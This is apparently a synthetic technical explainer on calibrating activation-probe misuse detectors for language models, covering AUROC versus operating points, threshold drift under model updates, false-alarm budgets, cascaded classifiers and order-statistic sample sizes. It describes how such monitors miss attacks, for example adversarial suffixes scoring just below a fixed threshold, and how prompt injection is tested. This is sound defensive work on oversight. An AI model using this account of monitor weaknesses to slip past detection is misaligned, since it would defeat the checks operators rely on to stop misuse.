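# Calibration and threshold drift of activation-based misuse detectors

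## What the detector computes and what its threshold does

An activation-based misuse detector is a small classifier whose input is a large language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a user's request. The detector reduces these numbers to one score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. AI companies use such detectors to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, for example. Training the model to refuse these requests is not enough, because users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model complies anyway. Detectors of this kind now run in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports findings that informed this deployment.

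An alarm can trigger either an immediate refusal or a closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a first stage that uses little compute sends the exchanges it flags to a second classifier that uses more. The first stage can therefore raise far more false alarms than would be acceptable in a detector that blocks users directly.

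The score and the threshold can fail separately. A detector may still rank harmful requests above benign ones while its threshold, chosen months earlier on different data, misses most attacks or flags several times as many innocent users as the operator intended.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a long vector of numbers called an activation. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and its activation vectors have 8,192 entries each. Activations contain information about the subject of the text, and a weighted sum of the entries is often enough to extract it. The classifier that extracts this information is called a probe, and the model that produces the activations is called the underlying model.

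Suppose a request $x$ has $n$ tokens, with activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ at the chosen layer. A linear probe has a weight vector $w$, with one weight per entry, and a constant $b$. Its score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top a_j + b .$$

The weights come from labelled examples. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and fitted each probe on 3,200 of these by logistic regression, which picks $w$ and $b$ so that the sigmoid $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ is near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for benign ones. Before fitting, they rescaled each entry of the averaged activation using the means and standard deviations of the training prompts, so those constants are also part of the detector.

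Averaging over tokens is one form of pooling, the step that turns a request of any length into a single number. If 50 harmful tokens in a document of 5,000 each score 6 points above the rest, the average rises by only 0.06. Taking the highest token score instead keeps the full 6 points, but one token is more likely to score high by accident in a long benign document. As a compromise, Cunningham and colleagues average over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that a single token cannot mark a whole exchange as harmful. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B for finding conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did best by a small margin, and a probe on the last token alone did consistently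 badly. The pooling rule matters for the threshold because it determines which changes in traffic will move the scores. For example, longer documents can push an average down and a maximum up.

All these designs are appealing because they add little computation to what the underlying model already does to produce its activations. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an averaging probe adds about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running Llama-3.3-70B a second time as a separate monitor takes about 140 billion. An operator can therefore score every request with these detectors.

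### The alarm rule and its error rates

The detector raises an alarm when $s(x) > T$, where $T$ is the threshold. Comparing $\sigma(s(x))$ with $\sigma(T)$ gives the same alarms, because the sigmoid preserves order.

In a small example, ten benign requests score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.6, and five harmful ones score 1.8, 2.6, 3.1, 3.9 and 4.5. With $T = 3.0$, one of the ten benign requests raises an alarm, so the false-positive rate (FPR) is 10%. Three of the five harmful requests raise an alarm, so the detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is 60% and the miss rate is 40%. The pair (10%, 60%) is the operating point. Lowering $T$ to 2.5 moves it to (20%, 80%).

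AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most common summary of a detector's quality. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so it does not depend on the threshold $T$. In the example, the harmful request has the higher score in 43 of the $5 \times 10 = 50$ such pairs, so AUROC is 0.86.

In practice an operator usually starts from a false-positive budget $\alpha$, the FPR they are willing to tolerate, and works backwards. The recipe in Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), *Beyond AUROC*, is the standard one: score a held-out set of benign requests $C$, the calibration set, and place the threshold at the point that a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceeds,

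$$T_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 benign examples, $T$ lands near the tenth-highest score. The realised FPR is then the share of some other set of benign requests that scores above this $T$, and it need not equal $\alpha$. No harmful example enters the calculation. The operator chooses the FPR and has to accept whatever detection rate comes with it.

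That detection rate can be low even when AUROC is high. The best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% FPR, although the probes' mean AUROC exceeded 0.91. This can happen because AUROC averages the detection rate over every possible FPR, including rates nobody would use, such as 30% or 60%, while the threshold for a 1% FPR depends only on the highest-scoring 1% of benign inputs.

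Tehabsim and colleagues found a more extreme case with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored benign and malicious examples. They set its threshold for a 5% FPR on real user prompts and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against SAA, an attack that appends an adversarial string to the request. AUROC was 0.918, but the detection rate was 0.2%. On Llama-2, MTK's detection rate for the same attack went from 11% to 100% as the realised FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attack's scores were clustered just below the threshold. A linear probe on Llama-3 also missed SAA, but its AUROC was only 0.586. Tehabsim and colleagues call MTK's kind of miss an operating-point failure and the probe's a ranking failure. A small change of threshold can fix an operating-point failure but will do very little for a ranking failure.

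### Two meanings of calibration

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers' thresholds to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, meaning that they chose thresholds at which the system would refuse 0.1% of those conversations. Choosing thresholds this way does not establish what a score of 0.9 means.

Probability calibration is the agreement between a detector's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a detector is calibrated, about 90% of the requests to which it assigns 0.9 are harmful. Calibrated probabilities don't guarantee the intended operating point, or vice versa. For example, if a detector has perfect probabilities and every output is squared along with the threshold, the same requests raise alarms, so the operating point doesn't change. But the outputs are no longer calibrated, because requests that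 receive 0.81 are harmful 90% of the time.

Shire and Kim use "calibrated" only for the operating point and warn readers not to take it to mean probability calibration. Probability calibration matters when someone treats the score as a probability. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to forward uncertain cases to a larger model. Their probes' outputs were imperfect as probabilities, so they forwarded the cases nearest the median score instead of the natural choice, those with outputs near 0.5.

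### Which changes can move the operating point

Threshold drift is the movement of the operating point away from its intended value while $T$ stays fixed. To see what can cause it, write the two rates as

$$\text{FPR} = P(s > T \mid \text{benign}), \qquad \text{detection rate} = P(s > T \mid \text{harmful}).$$

With the threshold $T$ fixed, the false positive rate depends only on the distribution of benign scores, and the true positive rate only on the distribution of harmful scores. A change in the world therefore moves the operating point only if it alters at least one of these distributions.

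If only the prevalence of harmful requests in traffic changes, which statisticians call label shift, the false positive rate (FPR) and detection rate at a fixed threshold stay the same. Suppose the FPR is 1%, the detection rate is 40%, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A million requests then produce 9,990 false alarms and 400 true ones. If prevalence rises to one in 100, they produce 9,900 false alarms and 4,000 true ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from about 4% to 29%, so a map from scores to probabilities fitted on the old traffic becomes badly wrong. Pure label shift is probably rare for misuse, though, because a surge of harmful requests is likely to include new kinds of attack.

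A change in the mix of inputs can shift the FPR even if the probe scores each request as before. If 90% of benign requests are general ones with an FPR of 0.5%, and the other 10% are legitimate cybersecurity questions with an FPR of 5.5%, the overall FPR is 1%. If the cybersecurity share grows to 30%, the overall FPR rises to 2%. The detection rate stays the same because the harmful requests haven't changed. A new attack family, meaning a group of jailbreak prompts produced by one method, can lower the detection rate without changing the FPR. A new instruction that the operator places in front of every request can change both. Such input changes are a practical concern, and Tehabsim and colleagues measured the drift that appears when a threshold chosen on curated prompts is applied to real users' requests.

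Finally, the operator may replace or fine-tune the underlying model. The same requests then produce different activations, but the detector still uses the values of $w$, $b$ and $T$ set using the old activations.

| What changes | FPR | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Benign inputs | can move | unchanged | can move |
| Harmful inputs | unchanged | can move | can move |
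| All scores, by the same amount | moves | moves | unchanged |
| Underlying model | can move | can move | can move |

### A uniform shift in scores

The fourth row of the table shows the simplest problem that AUROC does not detect. Suppose a model update or a new formatting convention adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation. Each token's score, and therefore the average, changes by $w^\top \delta$ regardless of the request's content.

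Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then gives an FPR of 1%. If harmful scores are also normal, with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, the detector catches the 37% that lie more than 0.326 above their mean. If every score then rises by 0.5 and the threshold stays fixed, benign requests raise an alarm when they lie more than $2.326 - 0.5 = 1.826$ standard deviations above their new mean, so the FPR rises to 3.4%.

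| Change in every score | FPR | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 20% | 0.92 |
| none | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |

In a million benign requests, the upward shift raises the number of false alarms from 10,000 to about 34,000. The downward shift is harder to notice and arguably worse, because complaints about false alarms decrease while nearly half of the detections are lost. AUROC stays at 0.92 throughout because it depends only on differences between harmful and benign scores, which don't change when the same constant is added to every score. Adding 0.5 to $T$ completely undoes the effect of the upward shift. This is the simplest form of recalibration, in which the threshold changes and the probe stays the same.

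Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, ran the same kind of test on constructed scores. A large uniform shift left AUROC at 0.8037, but the share of correct decisions at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, not far above chance. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. Varshney then shrank the component of the data that separated the two classes. This lowered AUROC, to 0.670 in the severe case, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. Because the scores were artificial, the results show what each failure looks like but not how often either one occurs.

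Real changes rarely shift every score by the same amount. When Shire and Kim modelled how benign scores moved across public model updates, they needed the change in spread as well as in the mean. A change in spread alone can raise the FPR. If every score in the example moves 20% further from the benign mean, the FPR rises from 1% to 2.6%. AUROC is again unchanged, because stretching the scores preserves their order.

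Some changes also damage the ranking. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports on five activation-based detectors with AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999 on their original kind of data. On Twin-70, a test set that pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the old thresholds, each detector flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing a new threshold from labelled pairs of the same kind still left an error of 0.229 to 0.329. Such a detector needs better training data or a different probe, because no choice of $T$ can repair the ranking.

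## Choosing a false-alarm budget and the unit it is counted on

An operator has to choose a detector's operating point before trying to keep it there. The right false-positive budget depends on how rare harmful requests are, what happens after an alarm, and whether the operator counts alarms per request, per conversation or per task.

### Prevalence and the number of false alarms

Cisco, which sells security products, claims that attacks usually make up less than 0.1% of traffic. Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

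| Operating point | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% detection at 1% FPR | 70 | about 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 40% detection at 0.1% FPR | 40 | about 1,000 | 3.8% |

If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the FPR, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate $f$ has to be about $\pi d$. If the detection rate $d$ is 70% and the share of harmful requests $\pi$ is one in 10,000, $f$ has to be about 0.007%.

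When misuse is rare, its exact prevalence hardly affects the number of false alarms, so an operator can set a false-alarm budget without knowing how many attackers there are. If a million requests arrive each day and reviewers can read 500 alarms, the budget is at most 0.05% of requests. Prevalence does affect how many of the alarms turn out to be real misuse.

In the table, raising the budget from 0.1% to 1% catches 30 more harmful requests and adds about 9,000 false alarms, or 300 for each extra detection. That may be a good choice if an alarm triggers an automatic check, but a very bad one if it blocks a paying customer.

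To choose thresholds for their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error in which one percentage point of FPR on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of miss rate, because attacks are rare. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, this treats a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the rule would favour the 1% budget in the table. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the same weights treat a missed attack as only about 100 times as bad. They weighted false alarms on benign cybersecurity questions one twenty-fifth as heavily as those on ordinary prompts. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short benign cybersecurity prompts.

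### A second classifier behind the probe

A second classifier that checks the probe's alarms makes a larger false-alarm budget practical. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms in the table's first row and 5% of the false ones, the system raises 63 true alarms and 500 false ones. That is more true alarms and fewer false ones than the probe alone produces at 0.1% FPR.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system at Anthropic. A linear probe scores every exchange (the user's input and the model's response) and escalates some to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score of an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic,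 or 55,000 queries per million, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million, for refusal.

The 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, including any harmful ones, so it isn't a measured FPR. Since harmful queries are rare, the FPR can't be much higher than 0.05%, but it could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic has described as the increase in refusals of harmless queries. Their own version of the older design is a closer comparison and shows a smaller improvement, since it refused 0.073% of production traffic. A two-stage system without a probe refused even less than the 0.05%, at 0.036%. The main benefit of the probe was that it reduced compute.

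The size of that gain follows from a formula in an earlier study from the same group. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the cost of a two-stage system as

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_1 + f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the stages and $f$ is the share of harmless inputs that reach the second. In the two-stage system without a probe, the first stage was a language model about a third as expensive as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the cost of running the second stage on everything. A probe costs almost nothing and escalated 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. This is the roughly eightfold reduction that Anthropic's researchers reported.

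The first stage's threshold also needs to be set differently. For the two-stage system without a probe, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of harmful exchanges from internal red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system. They accepted the resulting escalation rate. Detection takes priority here because the second stage receives only the exchanges that the first one flags. If the first stage flags 90% of harmful exchanges and the second detects 95% of those, the system detects 85.5%, and no improvement to the second stage can raise this above 90%.

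Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that some two-stage systems slightly outperformed the strong classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the first removed some of the second's false alarms. They warned that this advantage may disappear if attackers can find prompts that reliably fail to trigger the weaker stage. In later red-teaming, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe and five in 569,000 on the system without it. These counts are too small to rank the two systems, but they give some reassurance that the probe did not introduce an obvious weakness.

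Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one raise an alarm, and a language model decides the cases in between. The upper threshold needs a strict false-alarm budget because nothing checks its alarms, while the lower one determines which attacks pass without reaching the language model. The cascade used the language model for less than 10% of prompts and missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

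A 1% FPR can also be workable when alarms only lead to later review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a monitor that uses a short safety assessment written by Claude itself after each response, instead of a probe. It flags conversations for offline review without blocking anything. Anthropic reports a 1% FPR and says the monitor catches 78% of the conversations that a costlier classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both miss.

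### Requests, conversations and retries

A 1% budget per conversation is much stricter than a 1% budget per request, because a conversation gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm. Let $p$ be the FPR for one attempt and $n$ the number of attempts. If alarms on different attempts are independent, the probability of no alarm at all is $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

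With $p = 5\%$, this is 22.6% for five attempts, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty.

Attempts by the same user are rarely independent. Without assuming independence, the probability of at least one alarm in $n$ attempts is at least $p$, because an alarm on any one attempt is enough, and at most $np$, the sum of the separate probabilities. For ten attempts at 5%, it ranges from 5%, if the alarms always occur together, as they would for ten identical requests, to 50%, if no two ever do. Most conversations probably fall between 5% and 40.1%, the figure for independent attempts, because someone whose first message resembles a request for pathogen data is likely to send similar messages afterwards. An operator can't determine where in this range a service lies from per-request error rates, however many requests it tests.

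Dividing a conversation-level budget by the number of requests is a safe way to meet it. For a 1% budget and ten requests, this allows 0.1% per request, which keeps the conversation-level rate within 1% however the false alarms are correlated. But if alarms cluster heavily, the resulting threshold is far too strict and misses misuse that the budget would have let the detector catch. It is better to take the highest score in each benign calibration conversation and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those maxima. The calibration conversations must then be about as long as real ones. If users start having longer conversations, more of them will contain a false alarm even if the distribution of scores for single requests hasn't changed.

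The unit also affects the detection rate. Suppose a detector catches 40% of harmful requests and an attacker makes five independent attempts. The chance of at least one alarm is $1-0.6^5 = 92\%$, which is useful if one alarm leads to a review of the account. If an alarm only blocks the request that triggered it, the attacker has a $1-0.4^5 = 99\%$ chance of getting at least one request past the detector. The operator should therefore count alarms on the unit that the response acts on, such as the account or the request.

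### Locked thresholds in four settings

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested how well activation monitors perform when the threshold is fixed in advance and the unit is stated explicitly. The study covers four settings:

- **Models Under Pressure (MUP)** is McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark of high-stakes conversations. The unit is one input.
- **LASR** asks whether Llama-3.2-3B is about to refuse a request, before the model has written anything. The unit is one request.
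- **AgentDojo** tests agents, which are language models that use tools, against prompt injection: instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. The monitor predicts whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out the injected instruction. The unit is one security case, attempted ten times.
- **ST-WebAgentBench** has an agent operate customer-management software, and the monitor predicts failure at the task. The unit is a task template with several runs.

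None of these targets is a harmful user request, so the results apply to misuse detectors only by analogy.

In each setting, Gao compared a visible-text monitor, an activation probe, and a joint monitor that combines them. For calibration, Gao took the highest score among the negative attempts in each unit, then chose a threshold that would keep the false-positive rate within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, provided that new units came from the same distribution. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 negative calibration units, too few for any threshold to qualify, so Gao reported no operating point for it.

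| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Realised FPR / detection, 5% budget | Realised FPR / detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUP, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, activations at last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
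| ST-WebAgentBench, activations at last token | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations helped in the first two settings, especially under the tighter budget. On MUP, adding them to the text monitor raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% at the 5% budget. At the 10% budget the gain was under 8 points, and its confidence interval included zero. No monitor reached Gao's 80% minimum for detection. On MUP this was partly because the threshold was cautious. The realised FPR was only 0.7% under the 5% budget, so detection at a true 5% FPR would probably have been higher.

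The averaged-activation probe on AgentDojo shows the widest gap between ranking and detection. Its AUROC was 0.922, yet it detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% false-alarm budget. Different units explain part of the gap, because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold has to exceed the highest score among as many as ten attempts.

AgentDojo also produced a failure in the opposite direction. At the 10% budget, the activation probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and joint monitors on 15 (20.0%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The agent, benchmark and type of attack were the same in both sets, and only the users' tasks differed.

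In a follow-up analysis, Gao recalibrated the joint monitor for one, three and five attempts per case. Its realised FPR at the 10% budget was then between 10.6% and 11.8%, so the large overshoot appeared only with ten attempts. With one attempt per case, detection ranged from 0% to 96% depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used. An FPR or detection rate measured with retries is therefore a poor guide to how the monitor will perform on a system that tries each task once.

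The AgentDojo evidence is thin. Before running the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 positive cases but got 38, and so labels the result "support-insufficient". The detections at the 5% budget all came from one of the benchmark's four application suites. Every monitored attempt contained an injected instruction, so a "false alarm" here means that the monitor flagged an attempt in which the agent ignored the attack. The FPR on ordinary work could be quite different. Thirty-one cases included both safe and unsafe attempts, so they count towards both error rates. The AgentDojo test used one layer of one model and one attack, and Gao didn't measure the cost of reviewing or blocking. The study also can't show how often a monitor with a high AUROC fails in this way.

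### Metrics for low false-positive rates

Several metrics focus on the part of the ROC curve (detection rate plotted against FPR) that an operator might use. The simplest is the detection rate at a fixed FPR, usually 1%. It is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure detection at other budgets. It is also noisy because the threshold depends on only a few benign examples, such as the three highest-scoring ones in a test set with 300.

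Partial AUROC averages the detection rate over a range of FPRs, such as 0% to 10%. Averaging reduces the noise, but it weights all FPRs in the range equally, so in this example 90% of the weight falls on FPRs above 1%. An operator with a 0.1% budget therefore learns little from it.

Cunningham and colleagues, in their 2025 study of cheap classifiers, used log-space AUROC instead, which spaces the FPRs logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%. Scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1, it is

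$$\frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} \frac{\text{TPR}(f)}{f}\,df ,$$

where $\text{TPR}(f)$ is the detection rate at FPR $f$. The range from 0.1% to 1% now has the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.02 on this scale, compared with 0.5 for ordinary AUROC.

The metrics can give very different impressions of one detector. For the earlier example of normally distributed scores, with the harmful mean two standard deviations above the benign one, the values are:

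| Metric | Value |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 |
| Partial AUROC, 0% to 10% FPR (scaled to a maximum of 1) | 0.59 |
| Log-space AUROC, 0.1% to 10% FPR | 0.40 |
| Detection at 1% FPR | 37% |
| Detection at 0.1% FPR | 14% |

Real probes show the same pattern. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to require evidence from several parts of a conversation, so that a single technical term would not trigger an alarm. On biology conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2% over the strongest comparable probe, but detection at 1% FPR improved by 36% in relative terms.

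Log-space AUROC also has a weakness when the benign test set is small. One of He and colleagues' benign chemistry sets has 50 examples, so the smallest nonzero FPR it can measure is 2%. On a logarithmic axis, about 65% of the range from 0.1% to 10% lies below 2%. If the ROC curve is drawn in steps, the single highest-scoring benign example determines that entire part of the metric.

The choice of benign examples affects measured performance even with larger sets. He and colleagues tested their Llama probe on one collection of harmful chemistry requests against different benign sets. Its log-space AUROC was 87.6% against random WildChat conversations and 68.0% against WildChat conversations about chemistry.

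Optimising for the low-FPR region may help, but the evidence is mixed. Gao trained a LASR probe to maximise partial AUROC between 0% and 10% FPR. Overall AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while detection at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the realised FPR fell. A version aimed at the 5% budget detected only 57.4%, compared with 71.9% for the original probe. Gao had seen the test results before trying either version, so the improvement needs confirmation on new data.

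All of these metrics choose their thresholds on the test data. If Gao had reported only "detection at 10% FPR" for AgentDojo, the calculation would have picked a higher threshold that met the budget exactly, and the actual false-positive rate of 18.7% would not have appeared. Evaluators can only detect this kind of error if they fix the threshold before using the test data.

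## Setting the threshold from a limited benign sample

A threshold fixed in advance depends on very few examples. With 10,000 benign prompts and a target false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, about ten prompts determine the threshold, and another sample of 10,000 would give a different one. Order statistics describe how far the true FPR can stray from the target, whatever the distribution of scores, and give a minimum sample size for each target.

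### From benign scores to a threshold

The operator needs a budget $\alpha$ and a tolerance $\delta$, the accepted probability that the true FPR ends up above the budget. A common choice is $\delta = 5\%$, or 95% confidence. The procedure is then:

1. Freeze the probe, including its layer, pooling rule and rescaling constants.
2. Score $m$ benign prompts that played no part in fitting the probe.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
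4. Choose a rank $r$ from $m$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$, and set $T$ to the $r$-th highest score.
5. Raise an alarm only when a score is strictly above $T$.

The sample must be separate from the probe's training prompts. Because the probe has adapted to those prompts, it tends to score the benign ones lower than new benign prompts, so a threshold set on them comes out too low. Some detectors need a further split. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), on detecting manipulated inputs, uses one part of the benign data to fit the detector, another to put its outputs on a common scale, and a third to set the threshold.

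The word "strictly" matters when scores tie. Suppose a probe reports probabilities rounded to two decimals and 3% of benign prompts receive exactly 1.00. Raising an alarm at "1.00 or above" gives an FPR of at least 3%, raising one only "above 1.00" gives no alarms at all, and no threshold gives an FPR between 0 and 3%. The strict rule errs towards too few false alarms. It is better to set the threshold on the unrounded score before the sigmoid, where ties are rare. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, chose a linear detector because the sigmoid output of a boosted-tree classifier saturated at an FPR of around 0.1%. After testing, Gao found that the code had used "at or above" instead of "above". No test score equalled a threshold, so the correction changed no decision.

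### Why the plain quantile overshoots half the time

With rank $r \approx \alpha m$, the share of calibration prompts above $T$ equals the budget, but the true FPR exceeds the budget about half the time. This is because the sample's 99.9th percentile is about as likely to fall below the true one as above it, and a threshold below the true percentile flags too many benign prompts.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this with simulated data in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, with normally distributed scores centred on 0 for one class and 2 for the other. In each dataset they picked the lowest threshold with an empirical FPR of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, since it also selects a threshold whose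 estimated FPR only just meets the 5% limit.

In Gao's refusal-prediction data, the plain 10% threshold for the activation probe produced an FPR of 11.4% on the test set and detected 81.3% of positives. The more cautious threshold that Gao used produced an FPR of 8.7% and detected 77.8%.

### The order-statistic bound

To find a rank that keeps the risk of overshooting below $\delta$, replace each benign calibration score $s_i$ with the probability that a new benign prompt scores higher,

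$$U_i = P(S_{\text{new}} > s_i).$$

If scores are continuous, these probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. High scores have small $U$, so the true FPR at the $r$-th highest score is the $r$-th smallest of $m$ independent uniform numbers. This quantity has a known distribution:

$$\text{FPR}(T_r) \sim \text{Beta}(r,\, m-r+1), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{r}{m+1}.$$

The true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ exactly when fewer than $r$ of the $m$ values $U_i$ lie below $\alpha$. Each does so with probability $\alpha$, so the number that do is binomial, and

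$$P\big(\text{FPR}(T_r) > \alpha\big) = \sum_{i=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{m-i}.$$

The certified rank is the largest $r$ for which this sum is at most $\delta$. This rank gives the lowest permissible threshold and therefore the most detections. If scores tie, the probability of overshooting is still at most this sum, provided the detector raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold.

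The same calculation is central to Neyman-Pearson classification, which seeks the lowest miss rate subject to a limit on the FPR. Tong and colleagues call their procedure an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that outputs a score. In their simulation, it kept the FPR within the limit in at least 95% of datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the procedure in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, with defaults of 10% for both $\alpha$ and $\delta$.

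The bound requires the calibration prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution as future benign traffic. It does not constrain the detection rate. Harmful prompts hidden in the benign sample make the rule too conservative. Conformal p-values give a weaker guarantee that the FPR meets the budget on average over calibration samples.

### Minimum sample sizes

The strictest threshold the sample can supply is its highest score, $r=1$. The sum then has a single term, $(1-\alpha)^m$, which must be at most $\delta$. Solving for $m$ gives

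$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Budget | Minimum at 95% confidence | Minimum at 99% confidence | Sample for ±25% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 1,280 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 640,000 |

At 95% confidence, the minimum sample size is close to $3/\alpha$, because $\log 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\log(1-\alpha) \approx -\alpha$. This is the rule of three from medical statistics. If an event never occurs in $m$ independent trials, its rate is below about $3/m$ with 95% confidence.

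Published evaluations can fall below these minimums. Tehabsim and colleagues set both 1% and 5% thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. The fifth-highest score is certified for the 5% budget, but no score is certified for the 1% budget, because even a threshold at the highest score has a 13% chance of an FPR above 1%. With the threshold at the second-highest score, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.4%. They estimated uncertainty with 2,000 bootstrap resamples, which are random redraws from the same data. This gives an idea of the noise, but the resamples can't include a benign score higher than any in the original 200.

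These minimums apply only to the sample that sets the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that the guarantee requires no particular amount of training data, although a poorly trained probe will detect less misuse at the certified threshold.

A sample of the minimum size is also a bad place to stop. One unusual prompt then determines $T$, and the average true FPR is only about a third of the budget. The table's last column shows what it takes to measure the FPR with some precision, using a rule from Berlin. At a fixed threshold with FPR $p$, the 95% interval for the measured rate is about $p \pm 2\sqrt{p/n}$. Requiring its half-width to be a fraction $h$ of $p$ gives

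$$n \approx \frac{4}{h^2 p}.$$

At 0.1%, a sample of 64,000 narrows the interval to between 0.075% and 0.125%.

### A 0.1% budget with 10,000 prompts

With 10,000 benign prompts and a 0.1% budget, the plain quantile is the tenth- or eleventh-highest score, depending on whether the operator flags a prompt that scores exactly at the threshold.

| Threshold | Average true FPR | Central 90% range | Chance of exceeding 0.1% |
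|---|---|---|---|
| 11th-highest score | 0.11% | 0.062% to 0.170% | 58% |
| 10th-highest score | 0.10% | 0.054% to 0.157% | 46% |
| 6th-highest score | 0.06% | 0.026% to 0.105% | 6.7% |
| 5th-highest score | 0.05% | 0.020% to 0.092% | 2.9% |

The certified rank at 95% confidence is therefore 5. Four calibration prompts score above the threshold, so the FPR in the sample is 0.04%, less than half the budget. Lowering the threshold until ten prompts exceed it would increase the risk of overshooting the budget from 2.9% to 58%.

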